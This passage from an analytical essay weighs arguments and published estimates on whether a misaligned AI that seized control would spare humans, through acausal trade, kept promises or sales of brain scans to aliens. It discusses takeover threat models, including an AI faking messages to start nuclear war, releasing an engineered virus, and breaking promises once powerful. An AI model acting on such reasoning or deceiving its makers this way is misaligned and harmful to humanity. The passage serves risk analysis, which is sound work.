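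Habryka defended the essay against Matolcsi's criticism by arguing that it is useful to rebut bad arguments even if there are better ones, and more urgent when the bad ones affect behaviour. Greenblatt replied by comparing this to answering only the bad arguments against extinction risk because they change more minds than the good ones do. Matolcsi was sure that most readers took the essay to mean that no clever decision theory would save them and their loved ones if alignment failed.

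Habryka conceded that a section on the stronger argument would have improved the essay, and he drafted one. In the draft's dialogue, the Soares character admits that survivors could pay an AI to spare people in this world, but says he doesn't plan to spend his own share of the universe that way and that doing so would probably be a mistake. Matolcsi answered that anyone who takes this position should "forever lose the right" to move people by talking about their children dying. He didn't object to utilitarians who didn't make that appeal.

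Soares was often happy to add that an AI might sell people's stored brain states to aliens, but he didn't think such exotic possibilities belonged in every conversation about something most people would call death. He compared always adding this caveat to telling people to wear a seatbelt "unless anthropic immortality is real", which would mean that nobody can ever die. Even then, he joked, he would rather they didn't hurl themselves into the unknown, far from friends and family.

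The comparison works well for copies that wake up somewhere else, because most people would still say the original had died. It works less well for Greenblatt's claim that the trade could change what an AI does in base reality, so that ordinary people go on living on Earth. A seatbelt campaign would have to mention a device that stopped half of all crashes from being fatal, but it could reasonably leave out one that worked once in a million crashes. So whether the caveat belongs in a public warning depends largely on how likely the trade is to work, which the two sides disagree about.

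Habryka thought the caveat that the AI might "leave you alone" would mislead people even if it was technically true, because they would picture life going on much as before. He expected the AI to take apart everything people know and remake it for its own purposes. Even if distant humans traded for the people here, he thought the people here would be completely disempowered, and perhaps transformed so thoroughly that "dying" no longer had a clear meaning. In his view, anyone hearing the caveat would also need to understand that humanity had given up something of equal value in exchange. He thought it was more accurate to tell people that everyone they know will die.

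Greenblatt preferred to say that the AI might leave people alone, but that nobody really knows and there is at least a high chance that it would kill huge numbers of them. He also suggested saying that a takeover would probably kill billions, and that even if it didn't, it would be a serious, irreversible and likely mistaken decision. This wording was close to a sentence of Christiano's that Matolcsi had quoted with approval. Habryka objected that this got the scale of the loss completely wrong. He said that a few billion deaths amount to a few decades of population growth, while a takeover would destroy humanity's whole future. Greenblatt then added that a takeover would eliminate humanity's control over its future.

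The amended warning seems the best of those proposed because it includes the loss Habryka cares about most and would still be true if the trade worked. People who have heard only that everyone will die may stop listening when they learn of a serious argument that some would live.

But the longer warning may also frighten people less. Greenblatt suspected that most people wouldn't think it extremely bad if an AI took the universe and eventually left humans in control of the Earth and the solar system. Habryka believed that most people care about humanity's future and regard human extinction as far worse than a few billion deaths. Neither had a survey to support their view.

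### The promise of a young AI

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss bargains with AI in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI that could become superintelligent but is still weak enough for people to shut down. People offer to let it grow if it promises them a significant fraction of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares advise against the deal, because the AI would have no reason to keep its word once it was powerful.

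Some skeptics think people keep promises partly because a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a precise sense of when a good reputation is useful. They don't expect training to produce the same instinct in an AI. Even if an AI ended up with some preference about promises, they doubt that a world of happy, free people would best satisfy it. They point out that people often break promises once they become much stronger than the other side, as when Europeans drove Native Americans off land that treaties had promised them.

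Suppose a reckless rival is two months from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and an existing AI. Humanity and the AI would both gain from an honest deal, but people couldn't tell whether the AI meant to keep its promise, as with Soares's paperclip AI in a locked box. Even a sincere AI might be wrong about how it will think when it is smarter.

The supplement compares this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car has more than an 80% chance of working. If salesmen can see that a buyer can't tell working cars from broken ones, they bring out the broken ones, and the chance of getting a working car drops sharply, no matter how much the buyer needs one.

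This is a strong argument against releasing an AI just because it has promised to be generous. But like Soares's 2022 essay, it applies to people today and not to survivors in other branches. Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss those survivors when they make this argument. They accept that two superintelligences could make a binding deal if each could read and understand the other's mind, and the survivors would have a superintelligence of their own.

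One point in the supplement counts against the survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares note that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four, and they expect a mature AI to regard its younger self much the same way. Dai had said something similar about people who promise to pay for a rescue after they have won.

In *Resources for Chapter 5*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares refer readers to the book on whether humans would still be useful to an AI as trading partners, and on why it wouldn't leave them alone in such a big universe. A reader could easily take the page on promises to mean that no bargain of any kind could save people from a misaligned AI. Yudkowsky and Soares could follow Greenblatt's first rule by adding just a sentence or two to that page, explaining that a civilisation elsewhere might be able to make a deal that people here can't.

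## How much probability of survival the argument deserves

Estimates of how likely an AI is to spare people after a takeover vary widely, partly because the people giving them have different outcomes in mind. An AI might leave nearly everyone alive and free, or kill most people and keep a small population. It might also freeze people or scan their brains and revive them later, or sell the scans to aliens. On some definitions, any of these outcomes would make the claim "the AI will kill literally everyone" false.

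### Where people draw the line

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts humanity as extinct only if the AI takeover causes every human in this universe to die within 300 years. He counts people whom the AI scans and runs as software as still alive if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection. He counts people as dead if the AI rewires their brains without consent so that they approve of whatever it does.

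His earlier definition was a little different. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he didn't count it as killing if an AI froze everyone's brains and revived them later, or if it let everyone live a normal lifespan but then let civilisation end. Under the 300-year rule, the second case would probably count as extinction.

Soares sets a stricter standard for survival. He thinks an AI that cared slightly about something like humans might build an improved imitation of humanity, and he wouldn't count that as sparing anyone. By death he means the AI destroys your body and the bodies of everyone you love, even if some exotic afterlife follows. He and Greenblatt could therefore expect the same events and still give different probabilities of survival.

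Forecasts of "doom" are even harder to compare because people define the word differently. In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, run on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2025, about 80% of the 21 people who answered a question about its meaning didn't count humans losing power as doom. In a separate February 2026 survey, the median estimate among 59 respondents was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question combined the two outcomes, so the answers don't show how many respondents expected an AI to take control and leave people alive.

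### Sold to aliens

Soares thinks a sale of people's brain scans to aliens is more likely than a rescue by survivors keeping a bargain. In his 2022 essay, he described how a paperclip AI that kills everyone might first scan their brains, in case it later meets aliens who will give it paperclips for the scans. Friendly aliens might buy them and give the people a small part of their territory to live in. Soares didn't consider this a trade between people and the AI. People would have been killed and lost everything else, and would then depend on the aliens' competence and compassion.

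Selling scans of human minds to aliens avoids several of the conditions that a rescue by acausal trade must meet. The AI and the aliens can make an ordinary exchange when they meet, so even a purely causal reasoner might take part. The AI can store the scans for billions of years while it waits. The sale doesn't depend on whether humans succeeded in other branches, and the buyers can want the minds for any purpose. Before it destroys the originals, the AI only has to think that such buyers might turn up.

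Since the buyers can have any purpose, the result could be very strange. In a 2025 reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares asked what would count as survival if aliens bought several copies of the same person, waited billions of years before running a copy, or distorted a mind before restoring it. He had earlier imagined inhuman aliens who gave each human freedom and a budget of wishes, an arrangement that many humans would not survive. He thought most sales would include a step that most people would call death. He also took Greenblatt to believe that a sale was more likely than not, and doubted this because a sale seemed a rather specific outcome.

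Greenblatt expects some humans to be alive in the ordinary sense after most takeovers. A commenter on his notes objected that an AI hoping to sell people could store them using far fewer resources than it would need to house them for generations. Greenblatt replied that housing them would take almost no resources once the AI had other stars to use. Either way, the AI mainly loses a little time at the start, while it gathers people for scanning or moves them into shelters. He guessed that keeping bodies alive would take between one and a thousand times as many resources as scanning.

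His answer means survivors could offer enough to keep people physically alive, but an AI that can satisfy them with scans still has a reason to do that instead. Survivors who want living people would have to offer more, as Matolcsi proposes.

### Killed before the bargain takes effect

Even if survivors paid in full and the AI kept the agreement, most people might still die in the fighting, because the payment is tiny compared with what an AI at war stands to win. Suppose that killing one billion of eight billion people would raise the AI's chance of winning by one percentage point, and that the payment falls in proportion to the number killed. The full payment would then have to be worth 8% of a universe to deter the AI. Survivors who control only 1% of reality couldn't offer that much even if they gave up everything.

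Under Matolcsi's terms, an AI could also kill almost everyone, keep a few thousand people alive and free permanently, and still collect a fifth of the basic reward. In that case the trade would have prevented extinction without saving most of the people now alive.

Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of them on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. He expects a weaker AI to kill more people because it would have more trouble securing victory. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people. If there are several rogue AIs, one of them is more likely to gain from starting a pandemic. But an AI might need human allies for a while, which would be a reason to kill fewer people.

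Some commenters thought Greenblatt's estimate too low. One suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking human messages, then rebuild with whatever robots and factories were left. Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity, and that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Others replied that people who stage coups want a population to rule, which an AI doesn't need, and that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would find it simplest to release an engineered virus once it had enough robots.

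The comparison with coups is weak for the reason these commenters gave. Greenblatt argues more convincingly that mass killing early on would be risky and would provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waited could gain power gradually. By the end it might have little need to kill anyone. This depends on the AI having time to wait, and a rival AI could force it to act sooner.

In a longer reply posted in 2026, one writer argued that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or everyone. If people saw that an AI's factories were about to boil the oceans, they would fight desperately, and the AI would either lose or exterminate them. The writer compared this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of speeds and angles would kill half the passengers. The comparison gives a reason to expect one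 extreme or the other, but not to favour either. It also leaves out the effect of a payment for leaving some people alive, which would give the AI a reason to stop partway.

### The published figures

Only a few people have published estimates, and they describe them as guesses. One estimate in the table comes from a reader of Greenblatt's notes on the Redwood Research blog. The reader separated trade with other Everett branches from other reasons an AI might spare people.

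| Who and when | Outcome | Condition | Probability or share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | AI takeover | about 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | Everyone killed | Misaligned AI takes over | 33%, before he revised his figures |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | More than 99% killed | Misaligned AI takes over | 50%, later revised to about 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2023, revised | More than half killed | Misaligned AI takes over | about 40% |
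| Greenblatt, 2025 | Everyone killed | Misaligned AI takes over | about 25% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Average share of people killed | Misaligned AI takes over | about 50% |
| Reply to Greenblatt, 2026 | Average share of people killed | AI takeover | about 89% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | Insurance schemes matter | Kindness from other civilisations isn't already enough | 35%, or 20% on Soares's views |
| Faville, 2024 | Humanity largely survives through an insurance trade | Misaligned AI, and no cheaper way of surviving | 30% |
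| Reader of the 2025 notes | Trade with other branches makes the AI care a little | Misaligned AI takes over | 1% |

The three figures of about 50% measure different things. Christiano's is the chance of billions of deaths, which could mean a quarter of humanity or all of it. Greenblatt's 2023 figure was the chance that almost everyone dies. His 2025 figure is the average share of people who die, based on a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that about 35% of people do.

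The 89% estimate seems to rule out the outcome the optimists hope for, a takeover that kills fewer than 1% of people. Its author expected superintelligence to bring a 29% chance of extinction or of an AI keeping only a tiny population in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance of the AI killing between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance of its killing fewer than 1%. These percentages include worlds with no takeover. The 89% follows if every takeover leads to one of the two deadlier outcomes, and if the middle outcome kills half of all people on average. The expected share killed is then (29 + 4)/37, counting the people in the zoo as dead.

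### How much of this is due to trade

Christiano's estimate accounts for both cooperation between distant civilisations and the AI's own slight concern for people. He thought that if humanity died, the most likely reason would be that AIs at war with each other needed to grow quickly or seize resources. A trade worth a millionth of a universe would do little to prevent that, so nobody can take his 50% and subtract a benefit from trade.

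In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, and at first a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. He lowers the 20% to 15% because the AI might have a much stronger motive. That leaves about a 72% chance that the AI has a motive and acts on it. He also allows that some AIs might not want to expand quickly, and ends up with a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone.

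When a commenter asked how much of the motive came from trade and how much from the AI's own kindness, Greenblatt guessed 60% and 40%, but wasn't sure. He also thought each was more than 50% likely to be present. If kindness alone has at least a 50% chance, then trade is the only motive in at most 35% of takeovers. That 35% includes ordinary trade with aliens the AI meets, and Greenblatt gave no separate figure for acausal trade.

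By Greenblatt's estimates, even if a trade were certain to prevent every death from industrial expansion, the takeover itself would still kill about 25% of people on average. He also gives an 8% chance that the AI actively wants to kill many people, or to do something to them that amounts to killing them, and a 4% chance that this leads to extinction. Together, the two risks would leave about 30% of people dead on average, with a 9% chance of extinction.

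Greenblatt put the chance that insurance schemes would matter at 35% in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. This was his only estimate for such schemes, given at the end of his exchange with Soares, and he called it a wild guess. It is also a weaker claim than saying the schemes would save humanity. He agreed with Soares that kindness was more likely than a trade to secure human survival. By kindness he meant that other civilisations might buy people's lives from the AI without expecting anything back.

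Faville's 30% is the highest figure for trade as the means of survival. It applies only when nothing cheaper has saved people. Let *k* be the chance that they survive for some other reason, and *t* the chance that trade saves them if nothing else does. The total chance of survival is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*t*.

If *t* is 30%, trade adds 30 percentage points when *k* is zero but only 15 when *k* is 50%. Faville separately gave a 15% chance to survival through something like evidential cooperation in large worlds, in which an agent helps others because doing so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will help too. He gave another 10% to similar schemes that differ in important ways.

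He also listed reasons why an AI might turn the trade down. It might have a better offer that required all its resources at once, or finding a suitable partner might take more effort than the trade was worth. It might also dislike the limits humanity's successor placed on how it could use what it received.

One reader gave humanity only a 1% chance of being saved by trade with other branches, because humanity's failure was probably close to inevitable, so survivors would be rare and have very little to bargain with. The reader gave another 1% to the AI's own preferences, because training an AI to have lasting concern for people would require getting most of alignment right. The reader's estimate for survival through aliens was 5–10%, including both acausal trade and an AI keeping people to sell to aliens later. For this to happen, many aliens would have to be sad about the loss of humans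 in particular and unwilling to accept a trillion other happy beings as a substitute.

Faville and this reader differ mainly about the survivors' wealth. Faville expects a suitable AI to value the survivors' offer by how likely survival seemed before anyone knew how hard alignment was, while the reader values it by how many survivors there actually are. This disagreement could account for most of the gap between 30% and 1%.

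### Five conditions multiplied together

For trade to save people, someone must be able to compensate the AI and must choose to do so. The AI must understand the offer in time and accept it, and there must still be people left to spare. The percentages below are illustrations rather than published estimates, except for the hopeful figure for people surviving the takeover, which comes from Greenblatt's 5% chance that it kills everyone. Each row assumes that an AI has taken over and that the conditions in the rows above are met. The last column shows the hopeful total recalculated with the skeptical value for that row alone.

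| Condition | Hopeful | Skeptical | Hopeful total with this row skeptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors exist and own enough to pay | 80% | 5% | 2% |
| They choose to pay | 80% | 30% | 13% |
| The AI understands the offer in time | 80% | 30% | 13% |
| It accepts | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Some people live through the takeover | 95% | 50% | 18% |
| All five | 34% | 0.045% | |

The hopeful total is about 750 times the skeptical one, although the two estimates in any single row differ by at most a factor of 16. How much the survivors can offer in trade matters most because its range is the widest, and I chose that range to reflect how much Greenblatt and Soares disagree.

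If aliens offer the trade, rather than humans in other branches, Soares's doubt applies to the second row, because he questions their willingness to spend resources on strangers more than their wealth. Putting 80% in the first row and 5% in the second also lowers the hopeful total to 2%. The trade therefore depends most on whether someone is both able and willing to spend the resources.

The totals are chances that somebody is spared, so they overstate any one person's chance of being spared. If the takeover kills 25% of people on average, as Greenblatt guesses, the hopeful figures imply that any one person has about a 27% chance of being saved.

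The conditions are also correlated, so multiplying their average probabilities can mislead. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of AI. A powerful, unhurried one has a 90% chance of meeting each of the last three conditions, while a weak one struggling to survive has a 30% chance. The average for each condition is 60%, and multiplying the three averages gives 22%. But the powerful AI meets all three 73% of the time and the weak one 3% of the time, so the actual probability is 38%.

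Correlation can also make the trade less likely. An AI takeover is evidence that alignment was hard, and therefore that survivors are rare. If the first row uses the chance of survivors estimated before any takeover, the total will be too high.

### Does the argument rule out 80%?

When Matolcsi argued against putting the chance of AI killing literally everyone above 80%, he didn't say whether he was assuming a takeover. If he was, his claim requires at least a 20% chance that a takeover spares someone. If he wasn't, his claim is easier to defend, since someone who puts the risk of takeover at 85% would have to think a takeover has more than a 94% chance of killing everyone to put the overall chance of extinction above 80%.

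The answer can also depend on the definition of survival. Suppose that 10% of takeovers leave some people living freely, 15% leave only scans that aliens later revive, and the rest leave nothing. The AI then kills everyone in about 75% of takeovers by Greenblatt's 2023 definition and about 90% by Soares's. Matolcsi's claim would be right under one definition and wrong under the other, even if everyone agreed about what happens.

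Assuming a takeover and counting only living people, only the hopeful figures support Matolcsi. Someone who thinks the hopeful and skeptical figures are equally likely to be right should average them, which gives trade about a 17% chance of saving somebody, slightly short of 20%. If they also give a 10% chance to the AI sparing people for its own reasons, the total rises to about 25%, so they shouldn't be more than 80% confident of extinction.

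A skeptic can still reasonably go above 80%, so it would be too strong to say that Matolcsi has ruled that figure out. If they keep the same 10% for the AI's own reasons, they need only be about two-thirds sure that the skeptical figures are right. Anyone persuaded by Soares's case for correlated failure could easily be that sure.

His argument is much more effective against near-certainty. To be 99% confident that a takeover would kill everyone, a person would have to be about 97% sure that the hopeful figures are wrong, even if they saw no chance that the AI would spare people for any other reason.
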